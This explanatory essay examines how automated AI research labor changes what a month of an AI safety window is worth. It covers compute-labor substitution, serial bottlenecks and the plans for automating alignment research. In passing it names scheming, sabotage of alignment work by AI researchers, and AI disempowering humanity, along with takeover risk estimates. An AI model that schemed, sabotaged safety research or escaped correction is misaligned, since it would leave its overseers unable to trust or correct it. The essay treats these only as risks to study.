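# How automated AI research labor changes the value of calendar time in an AI safety window

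## What a safety window is and why it is measured in months

A safety window is the period in which people can study powerful AI systems, use them for safety research and still correct them. It begins when AI becomes capable enough to be useful to researchers and possibly dangerous. It ends when a rival overtakes the careful developer, or when AI becomes too capable to correct. Writers on AI risk usually give the length of a window in months or years, and readers tend to take that length as a measure of how much safety research people could finish in it. AI systems now do part of the research themselves, so length may no longer be a reliable measure.

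Much of this work is alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and to find out whether they do. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides it into empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. An empirical researcher might run experiments to learn which training methods improve a model's score on a test of deception. Conceptual research concerns what developers should aim for and how they could measure it. Direct work makes a particular system more aligned, for instance by preparing better training data for it.

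### What opens the window and what closes it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls nearly the same thing the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". First, the most capable AI systems must be able to improve safety radically if developers can get them to do that work. Second, those systems must have no real option of disempowering humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Because the second condition depends partly on the countermeasures, people can widen the sweet spot by improving them, and AI labor can help.

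*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of draft guidance for a responsible AI company, places the start of the window roughly where AI speeds up the labor of AI research and development about threefold. Before then, AI systems are too weak to pose major existential risks directly and do not transform safety work. Around that point, AI becomes very useful for safety research, and scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, becomes a serious concern. The roadmap is by its own description a very rough draft, so the threefold figure is better read as an approximation than as a measured threshold.

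Rivals can close the window even if the leading developer does everything right. If the leader stops making its AI more capable and moves its staff and chips to safety, the roadmap assumes that competitors will overtake it within 1 to 12 months. From then on, a competitor is building the most capable system, and the first company's safety research protects people only if that competitor adopts it.

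The window can also close as AI systems become more capable. Past some level, they could disempower humanity if they tried, and people would be relying on them to choose not to. Carlsmith calls this the "spicy zone". Developers could still use AI for safety research there, but they could no longer count on being able to correct a system that turned out badly. A developer might instead close the window on purpose through a handoff, in which AI systems take over nearly all safety research and strategic decisions from humans.

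Carlsmith's sweet spot is a range of AI capability, so how many months it lasts depends on how fast AI crosses it. A range that takes three years to cross at one pace takes less than four months at ten times that pace. He expects the pace to rise because AI that helps with AI research produces better AI, which helps more. He worries that developers will pass through the sweet spot too fast for it to matter, and that it may not exist at all if the first systems able to transform safety work can also disempower humanity. A developer can stay in the range longer by pausing there, but how long it can pause depends on its lead over its closest rival.

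### The plan to automate alignment research

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyzes alignment experiments with little human direction. Companies planned for such agents well before they could build them. By mid-2023, training AI systems to do alignment research was one of the three main parts of OpenAI's approach to alignment, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

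In July 2023 OpenAI made that pillar central. Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They argued that existing methods depend on people supervising AI, and that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They therefore proposed that humans first align something easier, an automated researcher of roughly human level. The company would then use "vast amounts of compute" (the processing power of AI chips) to scale up the work and align superintelligence step by step.

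The announcement also described how to align that first researcher. Developers would use AI to help judge work that humans find hard to evaluate, and would automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to confirm that their methods caught the worst cases. Leike and Sutskever gave themselves four years, until July 2027, and 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by the time of the announcement. They did not say how far time and compute could substitute for each other.

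That team no longer exists, but work on its plan continues. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028 and points out that such a system could also work on alignment. People at the company still set the priorities and judge the results. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says the purpose of automating research is to let safety research keep pace as AI begins to build itself. The agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) already search the literature, propose a training method and test it on a model.

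Carlsmith argues that if AI labor speeds up capabilities research while alignment research still waits for humans, AI will probably outgrow human control quickly unless developers hold back a great deal. His remedy is to use AI labor for alignment research too. Leahy and colleagues, whom he quotes, see an "ordering error" in this, because people need aligned AI before they can safely use AI to work on alignment. Carlsmith disagrees, but he counts sabotage by the AIs doing the research, and human failure to evaluate their work, among the serious objections.

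### How long the windows are in current plans

Plans for using a window assume very different amounts of time. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) arranges them by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to do.

| Plan | Who makes room for safety work | What they have to spend |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
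| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading AI company, which uses its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with minimal institutional support | Limited compute |

Below these he places a Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort and the main task is to raise political will.

Plan A deliberately slows the transition to superintelligence, usually called takeoff, so that it takes ten years. Marsh calls this a "ten year takeoff" in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. Similarly, in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

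In Plans B and C, the figure is a lead, the number of months by which a developer is ahead of its closest rival. A lead yields time for safety only when the developer "burns" it by pausing while others catch up. The lead is also a poor guide to the length of the whole window. Under the roadmap, the company keeps part of its lead in reserve so that the AI systems have some room to proceed safely after a handoff, but safety work with strong AI begins before the pause. A company with a six-month lead might therefore pause for less than six months and still have a window longer than six months.

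Plan D has no set length because nobody has set any time aside. The company keeps training more capable systems whatever its safety staff think. *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank, describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with maybe ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. These people cannot get an extra month. They have their own hours, a share of the chips and whatever AI the company lets them use, so Plan D is already described in terms of labor and compute.

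Marsh thinks Plans C and D are the most likely and Plan A the least. If he is right, a window of several years is unlikely, and the practical question is what people could do with a few months or with no reserved time.

These spans are all assumptions about how far ahead a developer might be and how much of that lead its leaders would give up, and they vary between writers. The roadmap's Plan C allows 1 to 12 months, while Greenblatt's allows 2 to 9. His estimates of the risk of AI takeover are also tentative. They range from 7% under Plan A to about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E, and he has since concluded that moving from D to A would cut the risk by less than these figures imply. The differences between these estimates don't show the effect of time alone, because a world that manages Plan A has ten years but also an enforced international agreement and far more investment in safety.

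### What counting in months assumes

Months are the obvious unit for a lead, since the thing that ends it is the date on which a rival catches up. Using months to measure research takes a further assumption, which is that a fixed number of researchers works at a steady rate. In that case

research output = number of researchers × output per researcher per month × months

and, with the first two terms constant, only the last can change the result. Fifty researchers put in 300 researcher-months of work in half a year and 600 in a full year. Twice the window gives twice the research. For a human research group over a short period this is a fair approximation, because a group can hardly recruit and train many alignment researchers within a few months.

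The assumption does not hold for AI labor. A company can run more copies of an AI researcher as soon as it has the chips, and it can replace them all with a better model when one arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs AI agents that do the work of 5,000 researchers. In three months they do 15,000 researcher-months of work, which would take the group of fifty people 25 years. If research adds up this way, a short window with plenty of chips could produce more research than a long one without them.

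One claim about safety windows is that once AI does most of the research, output depends on compute and trust instead of months. Compute matters because it limits how many AI researchers a company can run and how many experiments they can carry out. Trust matters because a result that nobody is willing to rely on does not make the next AI system any safer. Carlsmith makes a similar reservation when he writes that AI labor could fully substitute for human labor in the limit, and adds that he means the limit of trust as well.

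The claim conflates the number of months a given job needs with the value of one more month. The difference seldom matters when human researchers work at a steady rate, but a faster rate reduces the months needed and raises the value of each one. Fifty people need a year to do a job of 600 researcher-months. If AI labor makes them ten times faster, they need about five weeks, and each further month adds 500 researcher-months of work instead of 50.

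The value of those 500 depends on what is left to do. If the job was the only one that mattered, a month after its completion is worth nothing, however much the AI researchers could produce in it. If there is ten times as much useful work waiting, losing a month means losing ten times as much research as before. A government deciding whether to pay for a delay therefore needs to know what the extra month would add, and an estimate that AI researchers could finish a certain alignment project in five weeks only tells it how long that project takes.

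## What a month produces: labor, compute, specification and review

An alignment research project has three stages. Specification means choosing a question and writing down the data, the tools and the measure of success. Execution means writing code, running experiments and analyzing the results. Review means checking the outcome and deciding whether to rely on it. The work AI agents have taken over so far is mostly execution. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

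If each stage has its own workers and projects move through continuously, the slowest stage sets the rate:

finished projects = months × the lowest of three monthly rates (specified, executed, reviewed)

If a group can execute 500 projects a month but review only 50, it finishes 50 a month. If it buys enough agents to execute 5,000, it still finishes 50 and has a longer review queue.

### An example with 1,000 projects

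In this illustrative example, a safety group of 50 people wants to finish 1,000 projects. Each project takes 3 person-days to specify, 10 to execute and 1 to review, and the staff finish each stage for all the projects before starting the next. Specifying the projects takes 3,000 person-days, or 60 working days for the group. By the same arithmetic, execution takes 200 working days and review takes 20.

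| Arrangement | Specify | Execute | Review | Total working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff do everything | 60 | 200 | 20 | 280 |
| Agents execute everything in a day | 60 | 1 | 20 | 81 |
| As above, with specifications written beforehand | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| As above, with twice as many agents | 0 | 0.5 | 20 | 20.5 |

Agents make execution 200 times faster, but the whole batch goes only about 3.5 times faster because people still need 80 days for specification and review. If the staff wrote the specifications before the window opened, review takes 20 of the remaining 21 days. Doubling the agents would then save half a day, while doubling the reviewers would save ten days.

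Calendar time still matters in this calculation. Review needs 1,000 person-days, so 50 people take 20 working days to finish it, however fast the agents are. The group could hire more qualified reviewers or check only a sample of the results, but any remaining review still takes staff hours, and the group can get more of those only by adding people or letting time pass.

Each month has also become more productive. In a month of 20 working days, staff working alone finish about 71 projects. If agents execute the projects, about 250 are finished, and if there is also a stock of specifications to draw on, nearly 1,000 are. Part of that last increase should be credited to earlier months, when people spent 3,000 person-days writing the specifications. Losing a month therefore means losing about thirteen times as many projects as before, if that many are worth doing.

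The example favors automation by assuming that the agents have all the chips they need and that all 1,000 projects can run at once, although the results of one experiment often determine what the next should be.

### Compute also adds up over time

Agents that do 10,000 person-days of research in a day need chips for two purposes: to run the agents themselves and to run the experiments they design. A chip does a certain amount of computation per hour, so

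compute used = number of chips × time

If the 1,000 projects keep all of one group's chips busy for a day, a group with a tenth as many chips needs ten days, which raises the total in the third row of the table from 21 days to 30. A promise of compute therefore means little without a stated duration. The 20% of OpenAI's compute that Leike and Sutskever announced for alignment would do sixteen times as much computation over their planned four years as over three months.

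Waiting also brings more compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab whose compute doubles every six months. The reference case assumes that the lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. If the safety team's share stays at 5%, the team can do twice as much computation per day after six months as at the start.

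The safety team can get a larger share of the lab's compute from customers or from capability research. Only taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives the team more time as well as more compute. If the pace of capability research varies with the square root of its compute, as in one of Gan's examples, moving ten percentage points of the lab's compute from capability research to safety triples the compute for safety and slows capability research by about 11%.

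Compute is probably less of a constraint on running the agents than on running experiments. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Experiments already take up most research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training of its models. The other 90% went to experimental training that did not feed directly into a public product.

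### What five researchers expected from 900 times the labor

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who considered a scenario with almost unlimited labor. Thirty digital copies with the same skills replace each employee, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person, so the company has 900 times as much cognitive labor. The company also gets enough extra compute to run the copies, but its compute for experiments and training keeps growing only at the usual rate.

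The five researchers thought that AI progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, far short of 900. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so having many more people to design them would not speed up progress enormously. Another listed many things the copies could improve, from the choice of training data to the design of the model, but said that each idea would still need testing on chips.

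The copies could get more out of their compute by monitoring every experiment, stopping the hopeless ones early and catching subtle mistakes before they wasted a run. Small experiments would gain most, because they are limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code. The researchers were less sure that many small experiments could replace a large one, since some methods work only at scale. One example from the interviews was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. The researchers' estimates of how much faster experiments would go if the copies shrank them wherever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold.

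The researchers also disagreed about how the speed-up would change over time. One expected three years' worth of progress in less than four months but thought ten years' worth would take three or four years, which means the speed-up would fall from about ten times to about three. Another expected it to rise, with three years' worth of progress taking one year and ten years' worth taking only one or two. If the first researcher is right, research would go much faster in a window of a few months than in one of several years, because the AI researchers would start by using up the improvements that need little compute.

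These figures are all guesses by five people whom the interviewers found through their own professional networks. Forethought thinks the five best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The interviewees were also imagining copies of human colleagues, whereas AI researchers will be better than people at some parts of the work and worse at others. Their reason for expecting much less than a 900-fold speed-up is more useful than the figures, and economists have a standard way to make it precise.

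### How far labor can replace compute

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. The one that dominates this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labor, each scaled to equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labor. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other.

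The formula is a kind of average of K and L. When ρ is 1, it is an ordinary weighted average, so extra labor makes up for missing compute at a fixed rate. As ρ falls, the smaller input counts for more. When ρ is minus infinity, only the smaller input counts, which is the rule that the slowest stage sets the rate.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labor can produce any pace of research with a fixed stock of chips. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements. The labor term L^ρ then shrinks toward zero as labor grows, and the pace approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). When σ is exactly 1, economists call the function Cobb–Douglas. The pace then has no ceiling, but each doubling of labor less than doubles the pace.

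Tom Davidson calculates the ceilings in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), giving compute and labor equal weight. The table's last column applies the same formula to the 900-fold increase from the interviews.

| ρ | σ | Highest possible pace with today's compute | Pace with 900 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times today's | 2 times today's |
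| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times | 5 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times | 10 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times | 17 times |
| 0 | 1 | no limit | 30 times |

According to this table, the interviewees' range of 2 to 20 times is consistent with nearly every value of ρ from −1 to just below zero, so their answers do little to narrow down ρ.

In a safety window, a ceiling limits how much labor can multiply what a month produces. If ρ is −0.2, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make each month worth up to 32 of today's months. Beyond that, only more chips, or more time with the same chips, would increase the total. If σ is above 1, a developer could in principle make up for any shortage of chips or months by adding AI researchers, at least in the execution stage.

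### The disagreement over the elasticity

Most estimates of ρ come from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, pointed to an elasticity of about 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing. That corresponds to a ρ of −0.4 and a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Davidson, who reports that economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, gives several reasons why AI research should have a higher value than a factory:

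- The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two. Automated research could change it by several factors of ten.
- They measure the effect of more workers. AI researchers would also become smarter and faster.
- Research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments at a given level of capability.
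- A ceiling below ten times today's pace seems implausibly low to him, given everything that abundant labor could do to choose, shrink and improve experiments.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. His last reason is the weakest evidence because it rests on intuitions about the quantity in dispute. The third is stronger, but it works only if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. A skeptic can reply that the useful experiments are close in size to the largest training runs and become more expensive as models grow. Davidson answers that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

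Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity, σ, in AI research directly, using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of compute to staff moved with the ratio of wages to compute prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs should increase its compute per employee by σ percent.

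The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, σ, depends on how compute is measured. With the ordinary measure, σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labor easy to substitute. When compute was measured by the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for, σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments. The estimates differ because computation became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew so fast. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. That implies they were replacing labor with compute if compute was getting cheaper, but paying more for experiments they could not do without if experiments were getting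 more expensive.

The conclusion therefore depends on whether experiments must grow with the models, and the data are too thin to settle that. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. An error in that ratio would not bias their estimates if it stayed constant over the years, but it could if the true ratio changed over the decade. In a later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, they call their own findings inconclusive and suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. It would be cheaper to vary AI labor instead of human labor, and cheaper still for companies to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

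Experience so far is consistent with the view that compute matters, but it doesn't show how much. Cunningham and colleagues cite self-reported productivity gains of roughly fourfold from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. Yet Anthropic put its overall research speed-up "well short of" twofold, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR explains that the two are compatible because research also depends on compute, and guesses that a twofold overall speed-up would need researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive. The CES formula with equal weights gives nearly the same result. For any ρ between −0.4 and 0, 3.5 times the labor raises the pace by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. With 900 times the labor, the same values of ρ give factors from 5 to 30, but today's speed-ups are too small to show which value is right.

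In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt grants that plentiful compute lets researchers get results despite bugs and badly chosen settings, but he thinks a huge increase in skilled labor would still help a great deal. His median estimate is that full automation would produce four or five years of AI progress in one year.

Davidson notes that economists tend to find weaker bottlenecks over longer periods, and he cites a possible explanation by the economist Chad Jones. In the short run, companies that suddenly have more workers cannot use them well, but in the long run they invent methods that suit the new mix of labor and other inputs. A window of a few months would then fall in the short run, when compute limits progress most. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks. If they can't, some of the first months of a window will go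 into learning how to use them.

### Whether safety research needs less compute

These estimates all concern research that makes AI more capable. Many people expect safety research to need less compute and so to gain more from automated labor. If so, safety research could catch up during a window even if developers kept most of their chips for other purposes. In the formula, with ρ at −0.2 and 900 times the labor, the speed-up is 10 when compute has a weight of 0.5. The speed-up would be about 90 if compute's weight in safety research were only 0.2, a figure chosen for illustration.

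There are good reasons to expect safety research to need somewhat less compute than capabilities research. Conceptual research needs almost no experiments, and at least part of alignment theory needs only thought and proof. Few published safety experiments cost nearly as much as training a frontier model. Researchers can often study deception or oversight by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it a little further on new data. One of Forethought's interviewees said that fine-tuning takes quite a small fraction of a company's compute and that talent limits it more than chips do. Capabilities researchers, by contrast, must eventually show that a method works at the scale of the next large model.

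The amount of compute that safety teams use today is weak evidence about how much they need. A team with a small allocation picks projects that fit it, and a team short of people cannot keep many chips busy. If AI labor removes the second limit, the first may take its place. Some safety work already has a large appetite for compute. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, wrote in 2024 that finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model had. (A feature is a pattern inside the model that corresponds to some concept.)

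Safety methods can also depend on the size of the model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to behave as people want, may not have worked on GPT-2. A test for scheming that works on a small model may fail on one capable of hiding its aims, so developers will want to repeat important experiments on their strongest system. Direct alignment work may involve retraining that system. Safety projects probably need more compute toward the end, when their results are about to be used on a frontier model.

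It is also unclear how much labor AI can supply to safety work. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher judged that better tools alone could have sped up a recent stretch of work by 3 to 5 times. In a later update, the researcher stands by that figure but says that current work on the same agenda is much harder to speed up this way. If a single agenda can change this much, an average speed-up for safety research is a poor guide to any particular project. The boundary of safety research is also blurry because, as Gan points out, legitimate safety work can advance capabilities.

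On balance, the claim is plausible for theory and small experiments, but doubtful for the work that ultimately makes a frontier system safer. Even where it holds, developers have little reason to think compute can replace months. In Gan's model, when much safety progress happens without dedicated compute, extra chips for safety help relatively little, while slowing capability research gives that progress more time. A safety team whose work needs few chips would therefore do better to ask for another month than for more compute.

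## Work that must be done in sequence

The 1,000 projects in the earlier example could all run at once, but research rarely divides into such independent parts. Serial time is the time taken by steps that must follow one another. It differs from total labor, which is the sum of everyone's working hours, and from calendar time, which is the number of days that pass regardless of the work done.

If twelve researchers each spend a month testing a different model, they put in twelve person-months of labor and finish in one month. A mathematician who spends a year on a proof, each step of which depends on the one before, also puts in twelve person-months, but eleven colleagues could not get the proof done in a month. For workers of a given speed,

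calendar time ≥ the larger of (total labor ÷ number of workers) and (the longest chain of dependent steps)

Extra workers reduce each worker's share of the labor, but they do nothing to the longest chain.

AI labor can mean more agents or faster agents. An agent that thinks ten times as fast works through a chain of reasoning in a tenth of the time. Ten copies of a slower agent take as long as one copy, because nine have to wait while the tenth finishes its step. Adding agents or making them faster doesn't directly shorten a training run. A model learns through a long series of small updates, each of which starts from the result of the last. Agents can't study the finished model until the run ends. A developer can shorten the run by using more chips, but the chips must keep exchanging results, so each additional one helps less.

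### Soares's toy model

The worry that safety research will run out of serial time predates the plan to automate that research. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) argued that safe AI would take more mathematics, and more insights that build on one another, than unsafe AI, which developers could cobble together from many pieces. On this view, faster economic growth would be bad because it would speed up unsafe AI more than safety research.

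Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later quantified the idea. In his toy model, it takes 1,000 person-years of research to align an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people).

| Part of the work | Person-years | How it divides | Least time it can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallelizable | 900 | 180 chunks of 5 years | 5 years, with 180 people |
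| Serial | 100 | 4 chunks of 25 years | 25 years, with 4 people |

With 184 people the whole job takes 25 years, and adding a thousand more people would not shorten it. Suppose that AGI is 26 years away and that researchers can get all 900 parallelizable person-years done in exchange for bringing AGI two years closer. They would then have only 24 years for chains of sequential work that take 25. Soares calls this trade a "death sentence", even though it completes nine tenths of the work.

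He offered the model as a reply to people who defend their capabilities research by saying it advances alignment even more. In his view, they give up serial time, which is scarce, for parallel labor, which will be plentiful once AGI is near and everyone takes the problem seriously. He considers research on the behavior of existing systems mostly parallelizable, since many people can make observations at the same time. He considers theory mostly serial, because he doubts that anyone gets something like general relativity without a researcher spending years reworking the basic concepts. He adds that a field sometimes has to wait for a new generation that has learned the old one's flawed concepts and is young enough to replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however large the field becomes.

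The arithmetic is sound, but the 25-year chains are an assumption, which Soares supports with impressions from the history of mathematics and physics. He says his actual view is more complicated.

### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

Soares also argues that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in about a quarter of the time. People able to lead research usually set off in a new direction when they enter the field. He sees no synergy between Yudkowsky's research program and that of Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, and thinks later arrivals have not sped up either program. But collaborators and support staff might double a leading researcher's pace. If each leader's direction takes 30 years of study to succeed, recruiting more leaders does not make the first success come sooner.

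One reply is that nobody knows in advance how long an approach will take, so more attempts raise the chance that one succeeds early. Suppose each researcher's time to success is random, with an average of 30 years and the same chance of success in every remaining year. Then the first success among *n* independent researchers takes an average of 30/*n* years. Ten researchers would wait three years on average, the same time they would need if they could divide a 30-year project perfectly among themselves.

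That assumption allows an approach to succeed on its first day. If every approach needs at least *m* years before it can pay off, the formula becomes

expected time to the first success = *m* + (30 − *m*)/*n*

If the work takes at least ten years, one researcher can expect to take 30 years, ten can expect to take 12, and a hundred 10.2. Working in different directions is therefore much less of a drawback than Soares's version implies, but adding researchers cannot bring the time below ten years. The formula assumes that every approach would eventually work and that the attempts are independent. Independence is doubtful for copies of one AI model, which tend to have the same ideas.

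Christiano doubted the claim that safety research is less parallelizable than capabilities research. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's post, he gave the whole chain of claims behind it a probability of less than 1%. He compared safety research to building a dam. He argued that engineers should understand a dam before they build it, but that it would be strange to conclude that adding engineers makes them less likely to understand it in time. Yudkowsky conceded that this was the main weak point of his argument, but still put the odds that safety work is more serial than capabilities work at between 2:1 and 4:1. Another participant pointed out that institutions such as peer review already help people divide work that looks naturally serial.

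The dam example is a good answer to the idea that a larger field would do harm, but it doesn't answer Soares's argument, which requires only one chain of sequential work that takes longer than the time left. Engineering projects can use large teams, but usually only after someone has worked out what to build. Soares thinks alignment has not reached that stage.

### Which premise AI labor changes

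In Soares's model, researchers think at human speed, so 25 years of thought take 25 calendar years. An agent that thinks 30 times as fast, like the digital copies in Forethought's interviews, would do the same thinking in 10 months. If the steps are experiments, the agent has to wait for each one to finish, as a human would. It also has to wait if a person must understand each result before anyone can take the next step.

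Most chains probably mix thinking and waiting. Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a job goes when only part of it speeds up, and Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If a fraction *f* of the work goes *S* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

In his example, making 40% of the work 90 times faster makes the whole job only about 1.65 times faster. The table applies the formula to one of Soares's 25-year chains, with an agent that thinks 30 times as fast as a person.

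| Share of the chain that is thinking | Time to complete the chain |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 months |
| 90% | 3.3 years |
| 75% | 6.9 years |
| 50% | 12.9 years |
| 0% | 25 years |

If a tenth of the chain is waiting, the time rises from 10 months to more than three years. Making the agent another ten times faster would then save only about eight months. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic, partly because the share of waiting may not stay fixed. An agent with a subjective year to plan each experiment might need fewer experiments.

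Automation's effect on the part of Soares's argument about generations is less clear. A developer can train a new model in months, whereas a new generation of scientists takes decades. But the new model learns from the same papers as the old one, so it may pick up the same bad concepts.

AI agents that think quickly also weaken Yudkowsky's argument about economic growth. In *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, Katja Grace points out that if output grows and the population does not, each person gets more done in a working life. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have divided up. She writes that this kind of growth "is like slowing down time". Her examples are robotic cars and better coffee lids, which save researchers a few minutes a day. The argument fits AI agents better because they speed up the thinking itself.

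Capabilities researchers would have the same agents, so the deadline would move closer too. If everything went 30 times faster, Soares's 26 years until the deadline would shrink to 10.4 months, and his 25-year chains of sequential work would take 10 months. People would still finish in time, but with only 12 days to spare instead of a year. Losing two months would then mean losing as much serial thought as five years allowed at the original pace.

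Fast AI researchers would speed up theoretical safety research more than capabilities research, because capabilities researchers spend more of their time waiting for experiments than theorists do. Yudkowsky and Soares thought that safety research was at a disadvantage because so much of it depends on insights that must come one after another. With AI researchers, this might become the easiest kind of research to accelerate, provided that AI systems can do conceptual work well and people can tell when they have.

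### The parallelization penalty

Additional agents also help with work that divides well, but usually less than in proportion to their number. They duplicate one another's work, wait for one another and spend time coordinating. Economists often represent this with a power law:

effective labor = *N*^λ

Here *N* is the number of agents relative to today, and λ (lambda) is normally between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 there is no penalty. At λ = 0.4, 100 times as many agents provide about 6.3 times as much effective labor (100^0.4).

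| λ | Effective labor from 100 times the agents | Agents needed for 10 times the effective labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 10 times as many |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 27 times as many |
| 0.6 | 16 times | 46 times as many |
| 0.4 | 6.3 times | 316 times as many |

Greenblatt says 0.4 is about the harshest value he has heard of and believes it comes from studies of software engineering. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Forethought uses 0.6 but says it knows of no good evidence for any value. Because Forethought also attributes half of software progress to compute for experiments, it multiplies 0.6 by 0.5 to get an overall exponent of 0.3. At that exponent, a hundred times more agents would make software progress about four times faster.

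The penalty applies to the number of agents, not their speed, so the same 900-fold increase in labor can produce very different amounts of effective labor. With λ at 0.4, 900 copies working at human speed provide about 15 times the effective labor of one person, while 30 copies that each think 30 times as fast provide about 117 times. Chips produce more total output when they run agents slowly, so a developer must give up some output to gain speed, which is probably worthwhile for work with long chains of reasoning.

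### The slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much a company would achieve if its researchers were slower than today's. They imagine three companies with the same total compute, about 10 million years of work by an H100, a widely used AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
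| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that has grown fast | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and his best guess is 20 times. If slow researchers would cripple a company but fast ones would barely help it, today's researchers would have to work at just the speed above which further gains are small, and that coincidence would need an explanation.

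The two steps might differ, partly because coordination gets harder as a company grows. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for this by making SlowCorp's workforce only 5 times smaller than NormalCorp's, while AutomatedCorp's is 50 times larger. The steps are then about equal if λ is 0.7 for the smaller change and 0.3 for the larger one. Greenblatt and Lifland also grant that a week is awkwardly short for people, who need days just to get started.

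A reader raised a more damaging objection, that AI companies have adapted their methods to the present ratio of labor to compute. If SlowCorp suddenly appeared today, it would struggle. But if AI research had always worked under SlowCorp's limits, engineers would have learned to finish large training runs in a day and would have automated much more of the routine work. SlowCorp would then do better, though nobody can say by how much. The guess of a tenth seems to depend heavily on imagining an abrupt change, and the argument is much weaker without one.

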